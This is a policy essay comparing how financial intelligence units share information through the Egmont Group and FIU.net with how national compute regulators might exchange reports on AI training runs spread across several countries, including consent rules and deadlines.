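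### FIU.net and matching

FIUs in the European Union have their own network, FIU.net, which Egmont's Principles name as an example of a channel that members may use instead of the Secure Web. FIU.net has long let units find out whether they hold records on the same person, a feature the Secure Web has lacked.

In outline, each FIU in this kind of matching converts the names and birth dates in some of its records into a scrambled form. The other units scramble their own records in the same way and compare the two. They can't read the original names, but they can see that an entry probably matches one of theirs. A unit that finds a match then sends an ordinary request for the details. Each database stays in its own country, and a unit learns very little about people it has no record of. Mistakes are possible because two people can share a name and birth date, and one person can appear under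 several spellings.

An upgraded version of FIU.net went live in February 2025. The European Commission developed it with the FIUs, and it can handle large datasets and connects more easily to the units' own software, according to IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*.

The Egmont Group wants a similar ability for its worldwide membership. In July 2025 the Heads of FIU agreed to improve the Secure Web so that units could identify and connect relevant information in different countries. By January 2026 the group had piloted data matching, and its leaders were reviewing the results of the pilots and of security audits. The group's statement after its July 2026 meeting mentions a training workshop on the Secure Web but no launch of the matching system, so the system was probably still in development.

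Matching would remove much of the difficulty that Principle 25 creates. FinCEN would not have to guess which country to ask about the beauty parlour's owner, because a match would identify the country. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC also mention more ambitious methods, including secure multi-party computation, in which several units analyse their data together without showing it to each other. They list these as technologies for FIUs to consider, which suggests that few units use them routinely.

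### How much do members use it?

The average unit sent about 163 requests in 2024, or about three a week. This is enough for the network to be part of an average FIU's ordinary work, but a large financial centre probably receives far more requests than a small island state, and some units may hardly use the system. The Egmont Group's headline totals are not broken down by member, and they do not show how many requests received a full answer, a partial one or none.

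The number of requests a financial intelligence unit sends doesn't reliably show how well information sharing works. A unit might send many because it is thorough, or because it doesn't check whether it needs the answers. It might send few because it is inactive, or because its partners volunteer most of what it needs.

The group gives an annual award for the best case, based partly on international cooperation. The FIU of the Philippines won in 2025 and Taiwan's in 2026. Such cases are good evidence that exchange between FIUs can produce results in complex investigations, but not of how often it does, since the group picks them from the most successful examples that members submit.

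### How fast and how good are the replies?

The most useful figures on speed come from the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), which drew on a questionnaire to the EU's FIUs. All of them generally answered requests, and the vast majority did so within the one month that Egmont recommends. Five countries reported an average response time of a week or less.

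These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported. An earlier study of EU units identified slow replies as a critical problem that could weaken both the analysis and the police work that follows. EU units also have common laws and their own network, so they are likely to be faster than Egmont members as a whole. The Egmont Group does not appear to publish comparable figures for its worldwide membership.

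A unit could meet the 30-business-day deadline for an interim answer every time without being much help, because it may report only that it has found nothing so far. The group's guidance recommends judging replies by their detail, relevance and coverage of the questions as well as their speed. Those would be better measures of performance, but somebody would have to collect them from the units that received the replies.

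Countries also assess one another under the FATF's standards, including how effectively each cooperates internationally, which they rate as high, substantial, moderate or low. The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) compared these assessments for Europe II, one of the group's eight regions, which includes Switzerland and Monaco. The FIUs of Azerbaijan and Gibraltar led the study, which covered 23 jurisdictions, according to the Egmont Group's *New Publication* announcement.

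Many of the region's FIUs were only moderately effective in international cooperation, according to a summary in AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group’s horizontal analysis*. The study found recurrent delays in cooperation, poor-quality reports from banks, too few staff and analysts, and police forces that didn't consistently use what FIUs gave them. The better performers had adequate resources and a clear system for prioritizing cases, and they shared information without waiting for a request.

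The ratings are an imprecise measure of the Egmont network because they also cover extradition and formal legal assistance, which courts and ministries largely handle. A country with an excellent FIU could receive a poor rating because its courts are slow. The findings about staffing and the quality of banks' reports concern the units more directly. They also suggest a limit to what better rules on exchange can achieve, because an FIU that can't analyse its own reports will have little useful information to send abroad.

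### What the Egmont Group has done about it

The July 2025 revision addressed several of these complaints. It added the 30-business-day target for an interim answer, the rules on urgent requests and the expectation of feedback on successful disclosures. Members should also set up a way to respond to emergencies. Outside the Principles, the group and its partners recommend standard forms, round-the-clock contact points for urgent cases, and AI translation for units that struggle with each other's languages.

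These are sensible improvements, but much of the wording is advisory. Members "are encouraged" to meet the 30-day target and "should" do most of the rest. The Principles as a whole are binding, so a member with a long record of poor cooperation could face the group's compliance process, which can end in suspension. A single late reply would be very unlikely to lead to that.

The lack of staff is harder to fix from outside. The group trains analysts and campaigns for better funding, but each government decides how much to spend on its own FIU. According to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, participants at its October 2026 summit found that resources were stretched even in wealthy countries. They also thought geopolitics was straining the trust that sharing depends on.

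The same participants also questioned the value of the whole system against financial crime. Businesses spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on complying with the rules, while the authorities confiscate comparatively little and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. Exchange between FIUs is only one part of that system, and may be one of the better parts. The Egmont Group describes complex money-laundering investigations and prosecutions as one of the least effective areas of the global system, even though information from abroad should help most in these cases.

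## Would exchange on request reveal a training run spread over several countries?

Exchange on request would probably not reveal such a run. It works when a regulator already has a name, a link to another country and a reason to ask. A company that divides a training run among several countries may leave every regulator without a reason to ask.

Suppose a developer based in Japan trains one model on chips in Canada, Norway and Malaysia. It rents the chips through three local subsidiaries with different names, from a different compute provider in each country. Each site performs 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the whole run takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Suppose also that all four countries have compute regulators in an Egmont-style network of ten.

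If providers have to report runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, none of the three files anything, although the run as a whole is above the threshold, so the regulators have no notices to exchange. If the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, all three providers file, and each regulator receives an accurate notice about a local company doing something lawful. The Norwegian regulator has no reason to think that its notice describes a third of a larger run. Even if it did, it wouldn't know to ask Canada and Malaysia, and the Egmont Group's rule against sending requests to countries without a clear link would discourage it from asking every member.

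The developer need not be hiding anything, since companies set up local subsidiaries for ordinary tax and legal reasons. The payments from the beauty parlour at least showed which country the money was going to, whereas a notice about a training run in Norway would not normally mention Malaysia.

Tax investigators have a similar difficulty when they don't know where a suspect is. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes how FCInet, a network started by Dutch and British investigators, uses encrypted matching so that investigators don't have to write to many countries. Encrypted matching might help compute regulators too.

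### A reply after the run has finished

Each site in the example has 40,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and used at 40% of that speed. The training time is therefore:

(4 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ (40,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 29 days

Egmont's target for an interim reply is 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days. Even if a regulator sent a request on the day training began and its partner met that target, the first reply could arrive 13 days after training ended. In practice, the regulator would send the request later. If providers had 15 days to file, as in the American draft rule, a request sent on the day of filing might get its first reply 57 days after training began.

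The EU sets much shorter deadlines for its own FIUs. *Article 31 Exchange of information between FIUs* (2024) requires a unit to reply within five working days if it already holds the information or can look it up directly. The limit is ten working days in exceptional cases and normally one for urgent requests. A compute regulator would have the notices in its own files, so five working days seems realistic. The answer would then arrive on about day 22, a week before the run finished.

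Regulators could gain more time by requiring notices before training starts, since developers reserve large clusters in advance. With a late answer, a regulator might still learn the true total before the model's release, because developers usually test and adjust a model after the main run. But the answer would come too late for the regulator to check the security of the sites during training, or to stop the company from using the finished model internally.

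A better deadline would fix most of the timing problem, but a regulator that never thinks of asking would gain nothing from it.

### Do developers spread large runs over distant sites?

Some training runs are already split between sites, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) estimates that the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts (MW), enough for around 80,000 households. It distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes computing power and nobody is in charge of the whole run.

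The Japanese developer's run is distributed training. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses. It trained its first Gemini model this way, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. Transformer also quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. Patel infers that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across several of them.

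Greater distances look feasible too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. However, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

None of this is evidence that a frontier run has crossed a national border, since a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could all be in the United States. In Europe, sites a few hundred kilometres apart may easily be in different countries, so European regulators would probably face the problem sooner.

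The run in the example is also small enough for one site. If each chip needed 2 kW, including cooling, all 120,000 would need 240 MW. Epoch AI gives the same figure for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, before a planned expansion to 1,200 MW. A developer that split such a run between three countries would need a reason other than electricity, such as a shortage of chips to rent or a wish to stay below a threshold. Much larger runs may need so much electricity that developers have little choice but to split them.

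Decentralised training would be harder for regulators because there may be no single customer to report. Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. But it thinks such projects are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade. A network of regulators can therefore reasonably concentrate on companies for now.

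### Lower thresholds

Lowering a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>25</sup> would bring in all three notices, but a developer could still avoid it by using more sites. The same 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP spread evenly over 13 sites comes to about 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> at each. At a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would need more than 120 sites, which is much less practical. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that it is probably possible to detect runs that developers divide to avoid regulation.

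Each reduction would also bring in more notices about smaller and less worrying projects, and regulators would hold confidential details about more companies. Many of these notices would be poor leads, like banks' threshold reports. Reports based on fixed amounts made up 60% of those the Dutch FIU received in 2025 but only 13% of the suspicious transactions in its own investigations, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

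A lower threshold would therefore give the three regulators notices to exchange but no reason to exchange them. If each notice had to name the customer's ultimate owner, as the American draft would have required, the Norwegian regulator would at least know that the company behind its local customer was Japanese.

### Asking the developer for the total

Japan could instead require the developer to report the whole run. This would catch the run at any threshold up to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, however many sites the developer used. It would also take little work, since one notice would replace three and no information would have to leave Japan. The EU already counts compute this way, but only for models that a company places on the EU market.

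The drawback is that the regulator depends on the developer's honesty. It could check the figure if the notice had to list the sites, the subsidiaries and the compute used at each. Japan could then ask Norway whether a particular subsidiary used about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP between specific dates. If the Norwegian provider's records showed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the Japanese regulator would know that something was wrong. Exchange on request suits this kind of check because every request would have a clear link to the country receiving it.

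Exchange on request would not help find a site that the developer left out. If the developer declared only Canada and Norway, its total would be 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and each country would confirm its share. Japan would have no reason to write to Malaysia. The developer might also be based in a country that has no reporting duty.

A list of sites would be more sensitive than a single total. If it leaked, competitors could learn a lot about a company's plans, and a thief could learn where to look for the model.

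### Volunteering the information

The Norwegian regulator might notice that the subsidiary had a Japanese owner and send Japan a spontaneous disclosure. If Canada and Malaysia did the same, Japan would have all three parts of the run. But three officials would each have to decide that a correctly filed notice about a lawful project was worth passing on. If each had an even chance of doing so, Japan would receive all three only one time in eight. If it received only two, they would total 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

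EU countries have differed widely in how much they use their discretion to share information without a request. The European Commission reported in 2019 that 16 member states had each sent fewer than 100 spontaneous disclosures through FIU.net in 2018, and six did not use that function at all. This was despite a legal obligation to share information relevant to other member states.

Spontaneous disclosure involves sending few notices, and an official can leave out anything too sensitive to send. It would be most useful when a notice contained something odd, such as a customer that refused to name its owner. For routine notices, whether the information was shared would depend too much on which official read them.

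### Forwarding notices to the customer's home regulator

Automatic forwarding would remove the need for that decision. Whenever a provider reported a customer with a foreign owner, the provider's regulator would send the notice to the regulator in the owner's home country. Japan's regulator would receive three notices of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each and could add them up. If the providers filed on day 15 and their regulators forwarded the notices at once, Japan's regulator would know about the whole run with two weeks of training left.

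EU law already requires something similar from FIUs. An FIU that receives a suspicious transaction report concerning another member state must promptly forward the report, or all the relevant information from it, to that state's FIU. A payment company reports to the FIU of the country where it is established, even if everyone involved in the payment lives elsewhere. FIU-the Netherlands gives the example of an Italian online shop that uses a Dutch payment company. If a German customer makes an unusual payment, the Dutch company reports it to the Dutch FIU, which shares it with Italy and Germany.

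The duty has applied since June 2017, but two years later the European Commission found that few countries complied and that only one had substantially increased the number of reports it forwarded. The EU's FIUs had concluded in 2016 that forwarding should depend only on whether a report concerned another country, not on whether the sending unit found the suspicion convincing. But they had no common test for which reports qualified, and they interpreted relevance in very different ways.

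Automation has since increased the numbers. Luxembourg's FIU received 51,130 suspicious transaction reports in 2024, according to CRF's *Rapport annuel 2024*. Most came from online banks, payment companies and similar businesses that serve the whole EU from Luxembourg. The great majority of these reports had no direct link to the country apart from the company's head office and the customer's account. The FIU now forwards the relevant information almost instantly.

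Cyprus has become a similar clearing house. Its FIU received 3,870 suspicion reports in 2024 and more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus-based cross-border firms drive surge in suspicious activity filings, says Mokas* (2026). Financial technology companies that operate across the EU from Cyprus caused much of the increase. The vast majority of the reports concerned activity abroad, and the unit forwarded most of them automatically. A country with many data centres and few AI developers could expect to receive and forward reports on training runs in the same way.

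FIU-the Netherlands received about 146,000 reports from foreign FIUs in 2025, down from 191,000 in 2024, and more than nine in ten came from Italy. The unit has no clear explanation for the fall. A regulator that relied on forwarded notices would need to check whether a country that sent few of them had few to send.

Volume would be a much smaller problem for compute regulators. If each of the ten received 20 notices a year about foreign-owned customers, forwarding every one would take 200 messages a year across the network.

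The loss of confidentiality could be greater. A notice may describe an expensive and commercially sensitive project, and the home government would receive it whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Some companies might be training abroad because they don't trust their own government.

### Sending only the essentials

FIUs have a lighter form of forwarding that would reduce this burden. When Luxembourg's FIU, the CRF, has a low-risk case linked to another EU country, it can send a short notice that it holds information about a suspect. It does this, for example, when a customer has refused to provide documents but nothing else looks wrong. If the other FIU wants more information, it sends a request.

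The EU is trying to standardise the choice between a short notice and a full report. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has drafted criteria that FIU.net could apply automatically, with the aim of preventing both over-sharing and under-sharing. The criteria were still under consultation in early September 2026. Separately, AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026) proposes common forms for the exchange. FIUs currently often attach documents in different formats and with different levels of detail, which leads to incomplete information and follow-up questions.

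A short notice about a training run could contain the customer's ultimate owner, the estimated FLOP, and the start and end dates. Japan would see three runs at about the same time, totaling 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The payment details, internet addresses and security information could stay in Canada, Norway and Malaysia unless Japan asked for them.

The sum could still mislead. The company might be training three separate models, which would produce the same three notices as one large run. Regulators could also count a run twice if a cloud company and its reseller both reported it. The Dutch FIU has this problem with cryptocurrency. If somebody buys €100,000 of it and then spends it, the statistics can show €200,000 in suspicious transactions. Compute regulators would need a common rule on who files and what counts as one run.

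Forwarding also fails if the regulators can't identify the owner, or if the owner's country doesn't belong to the network. Shared company identifiers might help regulators identify the owner. If the owner's country isn't a member, the rules could name a substitute, such as the regulator in the country with the largest share of the run, but someone would first have to know every country's share.

Even when forwarding works, only Japan learns the total. Canada, Norway and Malaysia have legal power over the sites, but each sees only its own third unless the Japanese regulator shares what it has found.

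One international office could avoid some of these steps by receiving every provider's notices and adding them up itself. When the European Commission consulted on a single filing point for suspicious transaction reports, businesses had mixed views but were open to it. The FIUs opposed it because they worried about language barriers, delays in urgent cases, their own independence, and the trust they had built with companies in their countries. Language barriers and delays would matter less with a few hundred notices a year, but governments would probably be at least as reluctant to give up control of information about frontier AI.

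### Where requests work well

The three short notices would give Japan a good reason to send requests. It could ask each of the other regulators whether the local subsidiary was training part of a larger model and how the provider had estimated the compute. Those regulators could then question the providers on Japan's behalf, as FIUs do with banks.

Requests are also productive for FIUs once somebody has a lead. In 2025, 236 of the 2,537 case files from the Dutch FIU's own investigations began with requests from abroad.

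Exchanges on request disclose little information compared with the alternatives. Norway would send Japan information about one customer, and the network's six other members would learn nothing. If a company's training runs raised no questions, its details would stay in the country that received the notice. This matters if governments are reluctant to join a network that gives foreign officials routine access to their companies' plans.

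A network of ten regulators would also be far easier to manage than Egmont. It would have only 45 pairs, so the staff could know one another and agree on a standard form and a short deadline. If each regulator sent a question to all the others once a month, each would receive nine a month, compared with 185 if Egmont's members did the same. Compute regulators could therefore relax the rule against asking many countries at once.

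The ten regulators would still do better not to use such requests routinely. If they asked all their partners about each of the 200 foreign-owned runs in a year, they would send 1,800 requests and give each customer's name to nine foreign governments. Forwarding would take 200 short notices, each to one government. Asking every partner makes more sense after a whistleblower reports that a developer is using an undisclosed site abroad, because the regulator then has a name and a reason to ask but doesn't know which country the site is in.

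## What does the prior-consent rule permit, and would it suit training-run reports?

If Canada, Norway and Malaysia forward their notices to Japan's regulator, other parts of the Japanese government will want to read them. FIUs handle this with the prior-consent rule. A unit that receives information from abroad may analyse it, but needs the sender's permission to pass it on or use it for a new purpose. The sender should normally agree, and since 2022 the recipient can sometimes treat silence as agreement. A similar rule would suit compute regulators, but they should treat silence as refusal.

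### The sender's conditions

Under the Egmont Group's charter, members exchange information freely for analysis by FIUs and keep it confidential. They need the prior consent of the unit that provided the information before they pass it on or use it for any other purpose.

Under Principle 38 of the Egmont Group's Principles, a recipient needs permission to give the information to somebody else or to put it to a new administrative, investigative, prosecutorial or judicial use. An FIU that belongs to the police could therefore break the rule by putting the information to a new use itself, without giving it to anyone else. Principle 29, added in 2025, requires the sender to state in its reply who may receive the information and what they may do with it.

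The Egmont Group's glossary of January 2023 distinguishes intelligence from evidence. An agency uses information as intelligence when it analyses the information or follows it up as a lead. Using it as evidence, or in support of evidence, is a different purpose and needs separate permission. For example, a detective could learn from a foreign FIU's reply which bank to look at, but might not be allowed to quote the reply in an application for a search warrant.

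Recipients must also protect foreign information at least as well as similar domestic information. This minimum depends on the recipient's own standards, so a report from a country with strict secrecy laws may be less protected abroad than at home. A sender that considers the recipient's protections too weak can decline to provide the information.

In some countries, the police or other agencies can search the FIU's database themselves. Since July 2025, such an FIU has had to store foreign information so that those agencies can access it only to the extent the sender has agreed. Otherwise, a tax inspector could search for a name and read a reply from Mexico's FIU without its consent.

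FIUs make these promises, but the police officer who eventually receives a file does not. National law can restrict what recipients do with the information. Under an Irish provision, *Exchange of financial information or financial analysis*, an authority that obtains information from FIU Ireland needs that unit's consent before passing the information on or using it for another purpose.

### What changed in 2022

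The charter on its own seems to give the sender a veto, but the Principles had already limited that veto in 2013. The Egmont Group's text from that year told units to give consent promptly and "to the largest extent possible" when a recipient wanted to inform a competent authority. A unit could refuse only if passing on the information:

- would fall outside the scope of its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing;
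- might damage a criminal investigation;
- would clearly do too much harm to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or its own state;
- would conflict in some other way with the basic principles of its country's law.

The unit also had to explain its refusal, but the 2013 text did not cover a sender that failed to answer. If FinCEN asked whether the police could see a reply from Mexico's unit and heard nothing, it had to keep waiting, even if nobody in Mexico objected.

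In May 2022 the Heads of FIU added that a refusal must be explicit, and that unless the sender refuses, the requesting unit may assume consent for the authorities it named in its request. The grounds for refusal stayed the same.

The amendment came out of a project on obstacles to information exchange. The group began the project in September 2018, after meeting many such obstacles in its work on the financing of the Islamic State. According to the Egmont Group's annual report for 2020–2021, the project identified 47 obstacles and made three main recommendations, including one to revise the principle on consent. Members also understood "prior consent" differently, and a second project produced the glossary to settle this and similar disagreements.

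Little public evidence shows whether the change has helped. Members counted 23,518 requests in the 2021 census, according to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2021/2022*, and 22,625 in 2024. These totals can't show whether it helped, because the amendment affects what units do with the replies, not how often they ask. Figures on how often units refuse consent and how long they take to give it would be more useful.

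Assumed consent also applies only to authorities that a unit named in a request, so it doesn't cover spontaneous disclosures, which far outnumber requests. The standard cover letter for a disclosure requires the sender's written permission before the information leaves the receiving agency.

The sample request form has the same condition, even though the Egmont Group last revised the guidance containing the form in May 2024, two years after the amendment. A unit that signs the form and then treats silence as consent appears to break its promise. The Principles should prevail because they are binding and the form is only illustrative, but a cautious official might still wait for written consent.

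Senders also keep a good deal of discretion, because each decides what its own fundamental legal principles forbid. The EU has tried to reduce this discretion among its members. Its *Article 34 Consent to further dissemination of information exchanged between FIUs* (2024) requires governments to notify the European Commission by July 2028 of the exceptional circumstances in which they would invoke those principles. The Commission will publish the list and report a year later on whether the exceptions are justified. The article has no clause on assumed consent, so an EU unit that gets no reply to a request for consent may have less freedom under European law than under Egmont's rules.

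### Police, tax office and prosecutor

Suppose FinCEN asks the Mexican FIU about the account in Juárez. The request names the FBI and explains that the two agencies want to know whether the beauty parlour is laundering drug money. The Mexican FIU replies that the account belongs to a car dealer, without objecting to any part of the request. Three American authorities now want to use that information.

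FinCEN can share the reply with the FBI because it named the FBI in its request and so may assume consent. Agents can then use the dealer's name to look for accounts at American banks. If the request mentioned only intelligence use, they would need further permission to use the reply as evidence.

The tax office wants the same name because the parlour's owner has declared a suspiciously small income. FinCEN didn't mention the tax office in its request, so it has to write to Mexico again. The Mexican unit can't refuse merely because the case involves tax. If the tax office is investigating fraud, and Mexican law treats that fraud as a crime whose proceeds can be laundered, Mexico has little reason to refuse. If the tax office only wants to collect an unpaid bill, Mexico could reply that this falls outside its money-laundering laws.

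A prosecutor wants to prove in court who owns the account. That would use the name as evidence, so the prosecutor needs Mexico's permission even if FinCEN has already shared the name as a lead. Mexico might refuse because it is secretly investigating the dealer, who would find out at the trial. Even if Mexico agrees, the prosecutor may prefer certified bank records, obtained through mutual legal assistance, to a short message from an FIU.

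FinCEN could have saved time by naming all three authorities at the start and saying what each wanted to do. The group's guidance recommends this, especially for urgent cases, so that the sender can answer the question and consent in one reply. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC also encourage senders to consent as widely as possible to speed up investigations.

### A Norwegian report in Tokyo

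Suppose Japan's compute regulator has received the short notice from Norway and asked for the full report. Besides the compute and the dates, which were already in the notice, the report gives the site's location and describes how the company protects the trained model. Norway has provided all this so that Japan can work out the size of the whole run.

Japan's export-control office would like to see the report because the developer may be moving controlled technology between countries. As with the tax office, the purpose is legitimate, but Norway never agreed to it, and Norwegian law may not allow the regulator to use training-run reports for export enforcement.

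The intelligence service wants the report too. It might use the details to warn the developer about hackers, which Norway would probably welcome. It might also use them to estimate how much computing power Norway has and who can rent it. Norway could approve the first use and forbid the second, but the officers who warn the developer would still have seen the details that could inform the estimate.

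The industry ministry wants to know which Japanese companies are training large models and why they rent chips abroad. It could use this information to design better subsidies, and also to help Japanese cloud companies win the customer back from the Norwegian provider, which had filed the report because the law required it. Norway would have good reason to refuse consent.

In Japan, the ministry responsible for industrial policy also administers export controls. If Norway released the report to the export-control office, the report could therefore reach the ministry Norway most wanted to exclude. Permission would have to name the office and the purpose, and the office would need its own storage.

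Some of Egmont's four grounds for refusal would suit training-run reports better than others. The first depends on members agreeing what the information is for. FIUs do, because countries broadly agree on what money laundering is, and the EU's article on consent defines "competent authorities" as bodies with a role in fighting it. Compute regulators have no comparable definition. If their agreement gave the purpose as "AI safety", an intelligence service could argue that almost any use of a report qualified.

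The second ground would seldom matter, since most reported training runs are lawful and not under investigation. Norway would rely mainly on the third ground, which protects the legitimate interests of companies and of the sender's own state. The EU left this ground out of its version, which may be reasonable among countries with common laws and a common court. But a compute network that copied the EU text would lose the protection its members needed most.

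The EU also waives consent for some reports that one FIU passes to another. The waiver applies when a business serves customers in another country without an establishment there, and the report has no link to the country that received it. Norway could rarely use a similar exception, because the chips would be on its territory. The exception might suit a country where a cloud reseller has only its head office.

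Norway would also need protection. To check the developer's figures, Japan might send a request that listed the sites in Canada and Malaysia. Norwegian officials would then know more about the run than their own provider did. The Egmont Group counts a request from one FIU to another as a disclosure, and a compute network should likewise apply its consent rule to both requests and replies.

### What permission can control

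A consent rule works best on documents. The Japanese regulator can keep the Norwegian report in a separate file, record who opens it, and refuse to send a copy to the industry ministry. Formal use tends to leave a trace, so if the report appeared in a court case or an official decision without permission, Norway would have evidence for a complaint.

What people remember is much harder to control. An analyst who has read the report can't be made to forget that a company is training a large model in Norway and will finish at the end of the month. The analyst may mention it to a colleague at the ministry, or take a job with a competing developer two years later. By then the dates would be useless, but knowledge of how the company organises its training might still be valuable.

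An agency can also act on a report and hide that it did so. Suppose the export-control office hears about the Norwegian site informally, then finds the same shipments in customs records and builds its whole case on those records. Norway might suspect that its report started the investigation, but the office could say it had noticed the shipments itself, and sometimes this would be true. FIUs have the same weakness, because their rules let agencies with permission to use a report follow its leads and collect fresh evidence elsewhere.

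Courts are a third difficulty. An agreement between regulators doesn't bind a judge who has the legal power to order disclosure, and a developer that challenges a fine may ask to see the whole file. Police can also seize documents, and the Egmont Group acted against the Vatican's unit over confidentiality after police searched it. A compute network could require a member that receives a disclosure order to warn the sender immediately and ask the court for a closed hearing, but the court might refuse.

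Freedom-of-information laws are easier to deal with. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, point out that American and British law both exempt information on grounds of national security. In the United States, this exemption covers information that the government has properly classified. Pistillo and Stix recommend that governments classify the most sensitive findings about new models, or at least mark them as controlled. However, only staff with security clearance could read classified reports, and a small regulator might have very few such staff.

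### Do governments share more when they keep control?

The main argument for the rule is that a government will send more reports if it can control what is done with them. Norway might let Japan's regulator add up three training runs, but not want Japan's whole government to study Norwegian data centres. If it had to share with the whole Japanese government or not at all, it might well choose not to share. The Egmont Group's long life is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, because every member has accepted the rule and there is no similar group without such a rule to compare it with.

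Research on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, gives some further support. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asks whether information the British and American institutes might send to their counterparts is commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could increase security risks or help somebody build more capable models. Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share information with the whole network if it raises neither concern. If it raises either, they should withhold it for now, although they might still share it with a trusted ally. Doubtful cases need a separate decision.

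Thurnherr's paper doesn't cover training-run reports, but its two questions divide them quite well. Regulators could freely exchange their rules for counting FLOP, much as Thurnherr recommends sharing standards and definitions of incidents. It's less clear whether they could freely exchange the estimated compute of a model already on sale. The expected capabilities of an unreleased model are more sensitive, as are the details of how a company protects it. Under the American draft, regulators would also have asked about security breaches in the past four years. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the most restricted group, because a leak could show a thief where a company is weak.

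Thurnherr warns that companies may also stop volunteering information that the law doesn't require if an institute shares their secrets too widely. The EU's notification can be little more than a compute estimate, so the AI Office depends on companies' cooperation for some of its information. A developer that learned a foreign ministry had its safety documents might go back to sending only the estimate.

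Pistillo and Stix are more optimistic about sharing across borders. They want institutes to warn one another about dangerous capabilities before a model is released, if the recipient can keep the information secure. They argue that governments already exchange sensitive material about banks, nuclear plants and cyberattacks every day. The British institute has also given its American counterpart the results of its tests on one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under an agreement between the two. That exchange is evidence that governments will share sensitive findings with a partner they trust, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a network of ten, some of whose members may be rivals.

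One argument against relying on consent is that the information is valuable to competitors. The Japanese developer's run would use 120,000 chips for about 29 days, which would cost roughly $167 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A competitor that knew the dates could guess when the next model was coming and bring forward its own. Pistillo and Stix worry that news of unreleased capabilities could start a race to release models and lead developers to neglect safety. A report on a training run contains less about what the model can do, but it may arrive months earlier than news of its capabilities.

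Governments would have more reason to break the rule with training-run reports than with financial ones. The FBI gains little if it misuses a Mexican report about a car dealer, and it risks losing Mexico's help in hundreds of other cases. A single report on a rival's largest training run could be worth far more to an intelligence service. The service may also expect few such reports in future, so losing later cooperation may matter less to it.

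Breaches would also be harder to spot. When the police misuse a bank's report, somebody may be arrested or taxed, and their lawyer may ask how the authorities knew. If a ministry uses a training-run report to choose which data centres to subsidise, nobody outside the ministry has a reason to ask. An FIU's operational independence gives it some protection against a minister who demands a file, but a compute regulator inside that minister's own ministry might have none.

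A consent rule would probably protect Norway against carelessness and open misuse by Japan, but much less against a determined intelligence service. It is still worth having, because most agencies follow written rules, and a clear rule gives an honest official grounds to refuse a colleague's request. Norway should not send anything that would do serious damage if Japan broke its promise. The short notice described earlier, with only the owner, the compute and the dates, therefore does more for security than the consent rule.

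### Should silence count as consent?

Compute regulators could copy the 2022 amendment. Japan would name the agencies that wanted the Norwegian report and share it with them unless Norway refused. Speed is a good reason to do this. Even if Norway had to reply within five working days, as the EU's FIUs do, its answer would arrive only about a week before the run ended. If Japan then had to write again for permission and wait another five working days, the run would be over by the time it could share the report.

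Assumed consent would also stop Norway from blocking Japan by doing nothing. A country that wants to attract data centres may be slow to help foreign governments question those centres' customers. If consent had to be express, the country could protect the customers by not replying, without having to defend a refusal.

On the other side, a mistaken disclosure could not be undone. If a Norwegian official is on holiday and doesn't answer the request, the Japanese industry ministry gets the report. FIUs run the same risk, but the usual result is that one more agency learns about a suspect. With training-run reports, a foreign ministry could learn the plans of a company that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

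Assuming consent when nobody objects would also encourage countries to list many agencies in their requests. Japan could routinely name its export-control office, intelligence service and industry ministry, knowing that an official would occasionally fail to object. Egmont's members have less to gain from this because they mostly want to catch the same criminals.

Governments that exchange military secrets already require express permission before the recipient discloses them. Pistillo and Stix describe an agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom under which neither side may disclose the other's classified information without prior written approval. Some training-run reports will be less sensitive than classified information, but the regulator can't always tell in advance which ones.

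The small number of requests strongly favours express consent. Suppose ten regulators exchange 200 reports a year, and the recipients want to pass each one to three other agencies. The senders would have to decide 600 requests, an average of 60 each, or just over one a week. An office can read that many properly. The Egmont Group needed a rule for unanswered requests partly because it has so many members, with very different numbers of staff.

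Express consent is therefore the better rule for training-run reports, and regulators can remove most of the delay by asking for consent in the original request. The reply form could list each agency Japan named, with the proposed use and a box for yes or no. Norway would have to fill in every box within the same five working days and give a reason for each no. Japan would treat an empty box as a refusal, but could report the missing answer to the other members as poor cooperation.

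The agreement should include an exception for emergencies. If Japan's regulator learned that hackers were copying the model from the Norwegian site, it would have to alert its cybersecurity agency at once. The agreement could allow this as long as the regulator told Norway the same day and the agency used the report only to stop the theft.

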